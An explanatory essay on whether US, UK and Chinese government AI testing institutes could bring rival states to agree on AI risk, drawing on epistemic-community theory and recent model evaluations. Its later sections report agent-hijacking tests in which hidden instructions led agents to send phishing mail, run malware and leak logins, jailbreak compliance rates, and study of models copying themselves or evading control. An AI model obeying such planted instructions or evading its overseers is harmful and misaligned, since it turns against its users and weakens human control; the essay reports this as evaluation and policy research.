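# Government technical institutes as channels for international agreement on AI safety

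## How expert bodies could lead rival states to agree on a risk

Several governments run or sponsor technical bodies that test artificial intelligence (AI) systems and write standards for them. The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and went by CAISSI by October 2026. In China several institutes share the work, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank and testing body under the industry ministry. CAICT belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network dating from February 2025 that the Carnegie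 Endowment (2025) describes as China's "self-described counterpart" to the institutes abroad.

None of these bodies makes law. They run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises an Oxford workshop whose participants also saw a role for the institutes in developing standards and coordinating the work of outside parties, with an international network to join up different countries' efforts.

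The United States and China lead the world in AI, and their governments distrust each other. The two governments might find it easier to agree on how to handle a danger if technical staff on both sides measured it and got the same answer. The countries can hold official talks between governments (Track 1), unofficial talks between experts who may advise them (Track 2), or talks that mix the two (Track 1.5). Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) argues for including more scientists in the unofficial and mixed talks to identify technical problems and solutions.

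Rival states would first have to agree on a risk framing, which is a description of a danger, its cause and who should deal with it. Suppose an AI model helps a user to culture a pathogen. One official may treat this as a product defect for the developer to fix and another as a national security threat for the intelligence services, and the two will write different rules although they have read the same test result. Even allies frame risks differently. Canada, the United States, Britain and the European Union all favoured risk-based approaches in 2024 but defined the levels of risk differently, according to Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), while Chinese policy more explicitly tied risk to sovereignty, social stability and national security.

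### The theory of epistemic communities

Political scientists have argued since the early 1990s about whether experts can close gaps of this kind. The standard account is by Peter Haas. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" who can also claim authority over the knowledge that policy in that domain requires. The members share four commitments:

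1. Principled beliefs, which give them a reason to act in the first place.
2. Causal beliefs about what produces the problem, from which they work out which policies would lead to which results.
3. Notions of validity, meaning criteria set inside the group for weighing and accepting evidence.
4. A common policy enterprise: a set of practices that they direct at the problem, presumably because they think human welfare will gain.

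It is hard for a group to meet all four criteria. Economists as a whole are a profession, because they share methods but not political aims. Keynesians share both and may form an epistemic community. Members of a pressure group share values but need not share a theory of causes. Haas adds a behavioural test that is harder to fake than any of the four criteria. If findings undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while a pressure group would carry on.

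The mechanism starts when a new technical problem leaves leaders unsure which policy they want. They may know their general aims (security, growth, staying in office), but the outcome of any policy depends on what other states do, and nobody can fully estimate the consequences. Often leaders notice how little they understand only after a crisis or shock, and then they turn to specialists. They need specialists to interpret a physical or social process and say what is likely to follow from each course of action, because raw data and guesses about a rival's intentions would not help them much.

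At this point the experts narrow the range of options that leaders consider by explaining which ones cannot work. In explaining the problem, they may also change what leaders take their own country's interest to be. If the specialists advising several governments belong to the same community, each government hears much the same account, because the advisers have read the same journals, met at the same conferences and accepted the same tests of evidence. The governments' positions then move closer together without bargaining. Finally, members of the community take posts in ministries and international secretariats, and their assumptions become part of routine procedure. Cooperation can then outlast the balance of power that first made it convenient.

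The same process could lead two governments to agree on a mistaken picture of AI risk, because it does not depend on the experts being right. Haas is explicit that these expert communities supply consensual knowledge, which is not necessarily true.

### The Mediterranean case

Haas had developed the idea by studying pollution in the Mediterranean, in a 1989 article and a 1990 book. In the early 1970s the coastal states knew that the sea was dirty, but they had little idea how much pollution there was, where it came from or how far it travelled. The United Nations Environment Programme brought marine scientists and officials together and supported monitoring in laboratories around the coast. The governments adopted a Mediterranean Action Plan in 1975 and the Barcelona Convention in 1976, with protocols on dumping from ships and aircraft and on emergencies such as oil spills. Pollution from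 land was harder to agree on. The ecologists held that rivers, factories and sewage mattered at least as much as tankers, but controls on those sources would be expensive for the industrialising countries on the southern shore. The governments still adopted a protocol on pollution from land in 1980.

The states that signed included Greece and Turkey, and Israel and several of its Arab neighbours. Shared monitoring had replaced ignorance about the pollution with a common diagnosis, which officials then carried into policy. Haas found that governments went further where members of the expert community had established themselves inside the state. Algeria's government, for example, had at first regarded pollution control as a brake on development, but it changed course as environmental experts gained standing in its administration.

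Three things may limit how much the case shows. Haas notes that some of the scientists who took part were allies who shared only some of the ecologists' causal beliefs and policy concerns, so the community itself was smaller than the coalition. The United Nations also supported laboratories in poorer countries, and help of that kind can secure cooperation without changing anyone's mind. Finally, scientists might help bring about a treaty without having the same influence on how it is run. Frantzi and Lovett, in *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, treated the role of science in the plan's daily operation as a separate hypothesis that needed its own test against environmental data.

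The larger difficulty in applying the Mediterranean case to AI is that no state's military position depended on its sewage. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) examines a harder case, nuclear arms control between the superpowers. It argues that an American expert community played a key role in creating the understanding on which the two sides came to cooperate. This community was a loose national group of factions that shared common ground against various rivals. So an expert community need not span both countries at the outset, provided that its ideas reach the other side. But politicians chose which ideas did so, which leaves room for explanations less flattering to the experts.

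### When experts should matter, and what else could explain agreement

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, summarized later research on when experts influence policy. Experts persuade more easily when an issue is new or complex, when leaders are unhappy with existing policy, and when the experts can reach all the decision-makers. They are better at setting the terms of an early debate than at swaying the final decision. They also have more influence if competing groups are divided, if respected quantitative data exist, if the problem concerns a natural system rather than a social one, and if their advice fits the norms of the institutions they advise.

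AI satisfies perhaps half of this list. The issue is new and complex, and evaluations produce numbers, although other countries will take these seriously only if their own testers trust the test. But an advanced AI model is a commercial and military asset that its makers keep changing, so it is a poor match for a natural system. Officials whose job is to win a race are also unlikely to welcome advice to hold back. Cross herself doubts that the degree of uncertainty predicts much, since world politics is normally uncertain. She thinks the experts' cohesion matters more, and would judge it by their selection and training, how often and how informally they meet, their professional norms and their common culture. If her hypothesis holds, American and Chinese testers who see each other only at summits start from a weak position.

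Shared knowledge can also fail to produce cooperation, or even end it. Haas reports that negotiations over international commodity agreements collapsed after a new consensus formed that cooperation would bring no joint gains. He also cites studies of pesticides in which countries as close as Britain and the United States, or Canada and the United States, responded differently to the same evidence. In the same special issue, John Ikenberry found that experts working on the post-war economic settlement reached agreement only in areas somewhat removed from political conflict.

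Even when two governments' documents come to resemble each other, experts may have had little to do with it. States may have picked experts who suited them. Chatham House warns that policymakers can co-opt, reframe or blame supposedly independent expertise. Haas accepts that leaders sometimes consult specialists only to justify a policy they already want, or to have someone to share the blame, but he thinks these specialists can still push policy somewhere the leaders did not intend. The order of events is the best evidence of whether experts had influence. If the policy came before the advice, and advisers lost their access once they dissented, the leaders were choosing experts to suit the policy. If a government moved away from its earlier position after hearing advice it had not wanted, the experts probably influenced the change.

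Powerful states may also impose their terms. Haas concedes that the international distribution of power strongly limits what expert networks can achieve. When terms are imposed, the weaker state signs because of money, market access or threats, its own specialists remain unpersuaded, and the agreement decays when the pressure lifts. If experts had persuaded the weaker state, its officials should go on applying the shared account after the stronger state has lost interest. Neither Washington nor Beijing can easily dictate to the other, so imposition is a more likely explanation for agreements between either of them and its smaller partners.

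Imitation is harder to rule out. *China and the U.S. AI Race* (Simmons, 2025), an honours thesis at Duke University, analyses the two countries' AI development as "mimetic rivalry", in which competition itself produces convergence. A ministry may copy a competitor's vocabulary because it fears falling behind, or because the words have become fashionable at international meetings. Imitation would probably produce borrowed terms with no tests to support them, and similarity on subjects that the two countries' experts had never met to discuss. Comparing public statements cannot settle the matter alone. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compiles such statements from technical and policy leaders in both countries. This is a sound way to find out whether people describe a danger alike, but it gives little evidence of who persuaded whom.

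Haas's own method for proving that an expert community influenced policy is laborious. The researcher has to identify the community's members and their beliefs, trace what they did, show their effect on decision-makers at several points in time, and find credible alternatives that were open until the experts closed them off. The researcher must also compare the case with countries where the community was absent, and with the years before it arrived and after it left. Much of this depends on drafts, briefing papers and interviews, which governments in a security contest are slow to provide.

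### Can civil servants belong?

All three national bodies answer to governments, so the people who work for them may not qualify as members of an epistemic community. In Haas's own scheme, bureaucratic agencies share neither causal nor principled beliefs and work largely to protect their missions and budgets. An official cannot easily pass the withdrawal test, because if the evidence turns against the ministry's position, she may have to keep defending it or resign. Ronald Krebs, one of the critics whom Cross answers, asks whether supposed experts are simply reflecting their own country's culture and strategic interest. Foreign partners have the same worry about experts in AI. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a China Focus prize essay by Yaqi Li, describes the state ties of CAICT and other members of the Chinese network, and notes that Western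 researchers have to consider whether a Chinese co-author's position is independent analysis or state-directed messaging.

The best reply is that experts get their influence from holding posts inside government. Haas argues that an expert community's ideas last because its members obtain such posts, and he cites research showing that officials' training and personal views affect how far they sympathise with their agency's mission. Cross goes further and gives examples of officials who act as a community even under formal instruction. Member states' ambassadors to the European Union take orders from their governments, which can punish them for straying, yet they tend to persuade one another and then promote the common position at home. When senior EU military officials receive rigid instructions that they know will break an existing consensus, they often stay away from the meeting and send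 a deputy to read the instructions out.

These examples show that officials under instructions can still belong to an epistemic community, but they come from allies with long habits of working together. American and Chinese officials have no such habits in AI. Cross would ask of any committee whether its members produce more than their formal duties require, whether they knew each other or trained together before they took their posts, whether they meet informally, and whether they keep to professional norms that do not depend on their office. By these criteria, individuals can belong to an epistemic community even if the institute that employs them does not, and the thing to watch is how they act when an instruction conflicts with a test result.

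### Kalish's test of the theory on AI

At least one study has applied the theory directly to AI safety in the two countries. *Existential Risk* (Kalish, 2025), a thesis in government at William & Mary, compares the United States and China between 2015 and 2024 to explain why a transnational coalition of researchers, scientists and advocates failed to achieve lasting influence on policy. Kalish found that the coalition acquired many of the attributes of an epistemic community, but that great-power competition limited what it could do with them. In the United States, the Biden administration was receptive to safety regulation at first, but political fragmentation, pressure to deregulate and a renewed emphasis on strategic deployment followed. In China, policy put ideological conformity and national security first, even though experts had state support and a place in the institutions. Kalish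 concludes that states can sideline even a robust community when its agenda conflicts with their ideas of power and technological dominance.

This result is a serious reason to doubt that the institutes could lead rival states to agree, but it does not fully apply to them. Kalish studied a movement that included advocates, whom Haas would place partly in a different category, and the study period ends before CnAISDA existed. Both countries also resisted the same agenda, so the comparison lacks a contrasting case in which the experts succeeded. The pattern is consistent with power politics, but the comparison is weaker evidence that power politics caused it.

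In China Focus, Li argues instead that research ties between the two countries held up well after 2025, but that findings do not reach policymakers effectively. American participants in unofficial (Track 2) talks depend on philanthropic funding and move in different circles from the security think tanks that brief Congress. Chinese participants are closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but less credibility abroad. Li proposes appointing people to take results from the talks to standards bodies, and recruiting more participants into government. If Kalish is right, these changes will achieve little, because leaders will set the findings aside even when they hear them clearly. Deciding between the two accounts requires cases in which a finding did reach leaders.

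### Four levels of agreement

"Agreement" can mean very little or a great deal, so it helps to separate four levels.

At the lowest level of agreement, both sides use the same words. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI since 2019. In August 2024 they published a joint glossary of AI terms in national security, which they updated in January 2026. It sets American and Chinese definitions side by side, and China Focus presents it as a way to help both sides communicate accurately, not to harmonise policy. Shared words can also hide a disagreement. *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes "safety" as a term that lets groups work together while each understands it differently. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the term covered issues ranging from civil rights to biosecurity.

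The next level is agreement on measurements, where two laboratories run comparable tests and can accept each other's results. This is the stated aim of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten institutes that formed in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed in December 2025. China was not among the ten founding members, so the Network is an example of institutes pursuing this aim, but hardly yet of rivals achieving it.

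Two sides agree on a threshold when they name the same point at which a risk becomes unacceptable. In March 2024, at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists listed five "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including autonomous self-replication and weapons development. The participants could not bind their governments. A line against self-replication also means little in practice until testers agree on how to tell that a model has crossed it, which suggests that people can declare a threshold before they know how to measure it.

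At the highest level, rival states take the same action. For AI, Washington and Beijing could each require developers to withhold any model that had crossed an agreed threshold. This would not require a treaty or even a joint programme. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposed "AI safety in parallel" as a modest and pragmatic path for the two countries. Parallel steps would count as the same action if they addressed the same danger in the same way, whatever each government called them.

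For any forum, report or joint test, then, it is important to know which of these levels the two sides reached and whether scientists, officials or an outside convener got them there. It is just as important to know whether anyone with the power to decide received the result and, if agreement went no further, whether the experts could not agree on more or their governments refused to follow them.

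## The United States: NIST and its AI centre

Congress founded NIST's predecessor in 1901 to keep the country's standards of measurement. NIST cannot license a product, fine a company or stop a sale. It has influence only when others choose to use its work, as when a regulator writes a NIST method into a rule or a foreign government borrows one because writing its own would take years. So NIST can offer rival states terms and measurements, but others decide the thresholds and what action to take.

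### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's best-known contribution to the vocabulary is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023 at Congress's request. In it, NIST defines risk by how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It divides an organisation's work into four functions: "govern" (settle who is responsible), "map" (describe what a system is for and whom it may affect), "measure" (test the system) and "manage" (act on the results). NIST set no level of acceptable risk, so each organisation has to choose its own within whatever law applies.

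The framework does not define how much risk is acceptable, so other governments could easily adopt its vocabulary without accepting an American judgement on that question. Japan's AI safety institute translated the framework into Japanese. In October 2023 NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a crosswalk, a table that matches the provisions of one document to those of another so that a company can use the same records for both. NIST and Japanese officials made similar tables in 2024 for Japan's guidelines for business.

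Singapore and Japan were already friendly to the United States. For China, the more important route is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), because Chinese and American delegations both sit on the AI committee that ISO runs with the International Electrotechnical Commission. NIST adapted its definition of risk from an ISO standard and published a crosswalk that maps its own AI risk framework to ISO's guidance on managing AI risk. A Chinese company that follows the ISO guidance therefore uses some of the same concepts as NIST without adopting an American document.

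All of this is agreement on wording, which can change. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, so governments that aligned their guidance with the 2023 text may be using language that the US government no longer wants.

### Three names in three years

In November 2023, days after an executive order on AI, the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would develop tests and guidelines for the safety of advanced models. According to NIST, the institute's early work included a joint test of a model with the British institute before the model's release, and the first meeting of the Network.

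On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. A week earlier he had told the audience at an awards event that people would want somewhere to have a model checked, but "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The new centre would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and look for malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards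 and Innovation* (2025).

Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, read the change as a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. That seems right about the mandate, but the laboratory work changed less, since the old institute had also tested for cyber and biological dangers. The bigger change was the new task of assessing foreign AI. The Action Plan directed CAISI to study advanced Chinese models and publish the results, and to track how widely people use foreign systems and whether those systems contain hidden vulnerabilities.

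The centre's latest name comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* notice says the new term better captures the promise and rapid advance of the technology. The centre's duties barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists among them voluntary agreements with developers, evaluations of "U.S. and adversary SI systems" and work to ensure American "dominance" of international standards.

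The new wording makes CAISSI's measurement work harder to understand abroad. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" means a system far more capable than any human, but CAISSI now has to use the word for every chatbot. A Chinese official who reads about an American test for "SI" risks could easily misjudge what the Americans had tested.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

CAISI published its first assessment of a rival's models on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes how CAISI staff compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The best American model scored highest on almost all of them and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

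In December, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. It called the improvement over DeepSeek V3.1 modest, but that understates the results in its own table. On CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known software flaws, Kimi scored 50.5 and DeepSeek scored 36.7.

By May 2026 the centre was expressing the gap as a number of months. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

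*p* = σ(θ*i* − δ*j*)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A model facing a task that exactly matches its ability succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities that best fit the whole table of results, with equal weight for each of five domains, and puts them on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on any given task the American model's odds were about fourteen times better. V4 performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before, and so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

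DeepSeek's own technical report had already placed V4 about level with American models only two months old. Its assessment differs from CAISI's largely because of the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI itself scored V4 at 90% and GPT-5.5 at 96%, and their mathematics scores were even closer. V4 fell far behind on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private (44% against 78%), and on a set of abstract puzzles of which outsiders can see only a limited number (46% against 79%).

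CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing the results and included private tests so that developers could not train on the questions. These are good defences against any charge that it chose tests to favour American models. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it had set the model up properly. But CAISI still had to judge how to weight the five domains, and it estimated V4's cyber score from part of the test.

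Other estimates fall between the two. UK AISI put V4 and a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI likened that model's overall ability to that of an American model about six months older, and its cyber ability to that of one about four months older. A Chinese evaluator could accept that the best American models lead, at least on long and difficult tasks, without accepting any particular number of months.

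CAISI's findings on cost moved in China's favour. In September 2025 it reported that one American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best. In May 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Each comparison used only one American model, so neither shows which country's AI is cheaper in general, but CAISI did publish a result that undercut one of its own earlier headline findings.

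### A cyber test that several laboratories have run

ExploitBench, a public test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, is the best evidence that rivals could measure the same danger. The test contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The AI model being tested receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. A program then runs the attack and records which of 16 capabilities it achieved. The most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

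British and American testers jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench within a week of the model's release in July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives K3 a score of 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The two institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. They said that their network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate path for the attacker, and that K3's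 overall cyber rating was based only on ExploitBench.

Britain and the United States are allies, so their joint report is little evidence about rivals, but a third government and a Chinese company soon ran the same test on a Chinese model. Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but delayed publishing the new model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a model, and once they are public anyone can download and run it. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai wanted to finish security assessments first and would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. An observer they quoted thought this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay.

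Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench under what its model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls the official settings. CAISI published its own assessment of the model on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) quotes that assessment as ranking GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, also reported that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

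Japan's AI Safety Institute also ran ExploitBench. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the results. The table compares them with the other results as percentages of full marks.

| Model | CAISI | Japan's institute | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 21.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 32.6% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | about 61% (best of three tries) | 52.1% (one try) | about 54% |

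These results are close, given that the laboratories used different software and, for GLM-5.3, a different number of tries. The Chinese developer's and the Japanese government's results for how well a Chinese model can write attack code differ by about two percentage points. They didn't have to negotiate this agreement, because the test was public, anyone could download the model, and a program did the scoring.

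However, the Japanese institute nearly got it wrong. On its first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16, well below its predecessor. When the testers read the logs, they found that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted an attack for scoring. They changed three settings that govern how the test software handles the model's earlier reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34. They could not say which change had raised the score.

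If Japan and the United States had stopped after the first run, Japan would have reported that the model was nearly harmless while the United States called it the most dangerous of its kind, and each might have suspected the other's motives. Even CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 changed from 21.4% to 24% between two reports that July. Laboratories have to share their settings and logs, as well as the name of the test, to agree on measurements.

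All four groups may still be wrong in the same way. The flaws in ExploitBench were already public, so the models' training data may have included the solutions. The Japanese testers also pointed out that breaking V8 alone does not get an attacker past a real browser's other defences.

### Hijacking and safeguards

CAISI's most serious findings about DeepSeek concerned security. In an agent hijacking test, the model works as an assistant with access to tools such as email, and testers hide malicious instructions in the material it reads. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running the American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details in the simulation. The testers also used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals.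 With it, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

A Chinese laboratory could accept the general finding, since DeepSeek's researchers had acknowledged in *Nature* earlier that month that jailbreaks could lead their R1 model to produce dangerous content. The exact ratios are harder to check because CAISI keeps its hijacking test and its questions on cyber attacks and biology private. Publishing them would give attackers a list and let developers train their models against the tests. Another laboratory could build its own version from the same design, but its results would not confirm CAISI's exact ratios.

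Z.ai could fairly object to the comparison. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, but it tested the closed American models with their makers' extra safeguards switched on, including separate programs that screen for dangerous requests. CAISI acknowledged that tests on Z.ai's own service might have produced different results. Its method is still right for judging how people might misuse a published model, because criminals can download the weights too. It may even understate the risk, since anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's tendency to refuse. The results are weaker evidence about the safety of a Chinese company's online service.

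The centre has also reported some favourable results for Chinese models. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks it tried on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 succeeded. Against attacks that a program refined step by step, the model held out longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the American models. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused to help build exploits in the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI monitored for refusals. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. These mixed results suggest that CAISI was not simply trying to embarrass Z.ai.

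### The political yardstick

In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Scoring answers this way requires someone to decide which statements count as Party narratives and which of those are false. The evidence on some historical questions may be overwhelming, but no laboratory that answers to the Chinese government could endorse the list.

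CAISI's December report on Kimi K2 Thinking presented the results as a measure of censorship. It reported that the model agreed, on average, with about 26% of Party talking points when the questions were in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. This is closer to something both sides could check, since a Chinese tester using the same questions might well find the same gap between languages. The two would then disagree about whether it was a fault, because Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a Chinese regulator may see the model's agreement with Party talking points as compliance.

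The political measure also affects how people receive the rest of a report. Lutnick introduced the DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* reported that Representative Darin LaHood hoped the evaluation would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. A Chinese engineer who might have accepted the hijacking result would have read it alongside the findings on Party narratives and Lutnick's remarks. CAISI left the measure out of its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, which makes them easier for a foreign specialist to use. The centre's mandate still includes looking for malign foreign influence, so the measure could return.

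### Who controls the centre

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, in which the people who can test advanced models are not the people with the power to make decisions. CAISI had more testing expertise than any other part of the US government, and it had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but it could not block a release.

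The centre could not keep its own director either. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns four days after he took the job, because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. The Commerce Department then chose Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. Burns's removal was a bad sign for a body whose value lies in technical judgement. Few people outside the leading AI companies have tested the most advanced models at length, so the centre will find it hard to recruit if having worked at one of those companies can disqualify a candidate.

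In June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order. The pause was either short or selective, because NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and the reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed. NIST's list of the centre's work since the 2025 renaming includes full assessments of Chinese models that use American models as the standard of comparison. American developers mostly deal with the centre through voluntary agreements. The Chinese government probably sees a centre that examines American companies in private but publishes its verdicts on Chinese ones.

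The executive order set up classified testing of advanced cyber capabilities. National security agencies lead the testing, in coordination with CAISI, and decide when a system counts as a "covered frontier model". The order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but they may decline. The tests are secret because a published threshold could reveal what American agencies know about attack and defence.

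This kind of secrecy has a precedent at the Energy Department, whose laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. Asia Society sees the order as a step towards treating advanced models as a matter of strategic stability, which could one day inform talks with Beijing. But two states cannot adopt the same threshold while one keeps its own secret. The order may therefore limit what American experts can discuss with their foreign counterparts, even if it gives them more authority at home.

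### Can the same body rank a rival's products and work with it?

Asia Society considers the centre indispensable to any serious discussion of model evaluation with China, but "politically awkward" as a formal counterpart because of its part in sometimes politicised assessments of Chinese companies. A Chinese institute that helped the centre improve its hijacking test would be helping to generate bad publicity for Chinese companies. The centre also has orders to secure American dominance of standards, which gives it a reason to prefer tests that suit American products, even if none of its staff would act on that reason.

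The centre also has better access to Chinese models than Chinese institutes have to American ones. It can download most leading Chinese models and test them without permission. The strongest American models have secret weights, and their makers do not offer them in China, so Chinese institutes would have to rely on American results or test the weaker models that American companies publish openly.

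The centre's laboratory work has been better than its mandate suggests. It used the developers' recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce their published scores. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it adopted a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, without which the scores were 5% to 10% lower. Its staff let findings favourable to Chinese models stand. This partly meets Haas's standard for experts, that they follow the evidence when it turns against them, although none of these findings challenged the administration on a matter it cared about deeply. Burns's removal suggests that staff who came into direct conflict with the administration might lose their posts.

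A limited partnership therefore looks possible. The centre and a Chinese institute could run public tests on open-weight models from both countries and exchange settings and logs, perhaps with Japan's institute also running the tests. They could leave out private tests and political questions, and not publish rankings. The centre's staff could do this work now, but they would need permission from officials who have so far valued the centre mainly for its rankings.

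## The United Kingdom's institute and the international network

UK AISI dates from a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union attended, and all agreed to the same declaration.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) describes the dangers of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of the day. The countries named deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and they worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said the danger arises partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do. They agreed that developers of the most powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for making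 them safe.

The United States and China therefore accepted a complete risk framing in one text, covering a danger, its cause and a responsible party. But they agreed only on wording, because each country could still classify risks according to its own "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and nobody specified when a model would be too dangerous to release.

The institutes can take little credit for this, because Britain and the United States only announced theirs at the summit. Experts did have some part in it. The Frontier AI Taskforce, which became UK AISI, gave demonstrations to the delegates. The government later told the UK Parliament that attendees had found three dangers particularly pressing: misuse, sudden leaps in capability, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. However, this is the host's account of its own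 event, and diplomats usually settle the text of a declaration before the delegates arrive.

The signatories also resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". Ten governments formed a network of institutes a year later, without China.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ministers said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (UK government, 2025) that the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

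Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", while eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure from the original. Kyle seems closer to the truth about the institute's research. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. UK AISI still studies whether models can copy themselves, carry out AI research alone or evade attempts to control them. The British government therefore changed the institute's name but kept its work on the danger that the Bletchley signatories had called an issue of control.

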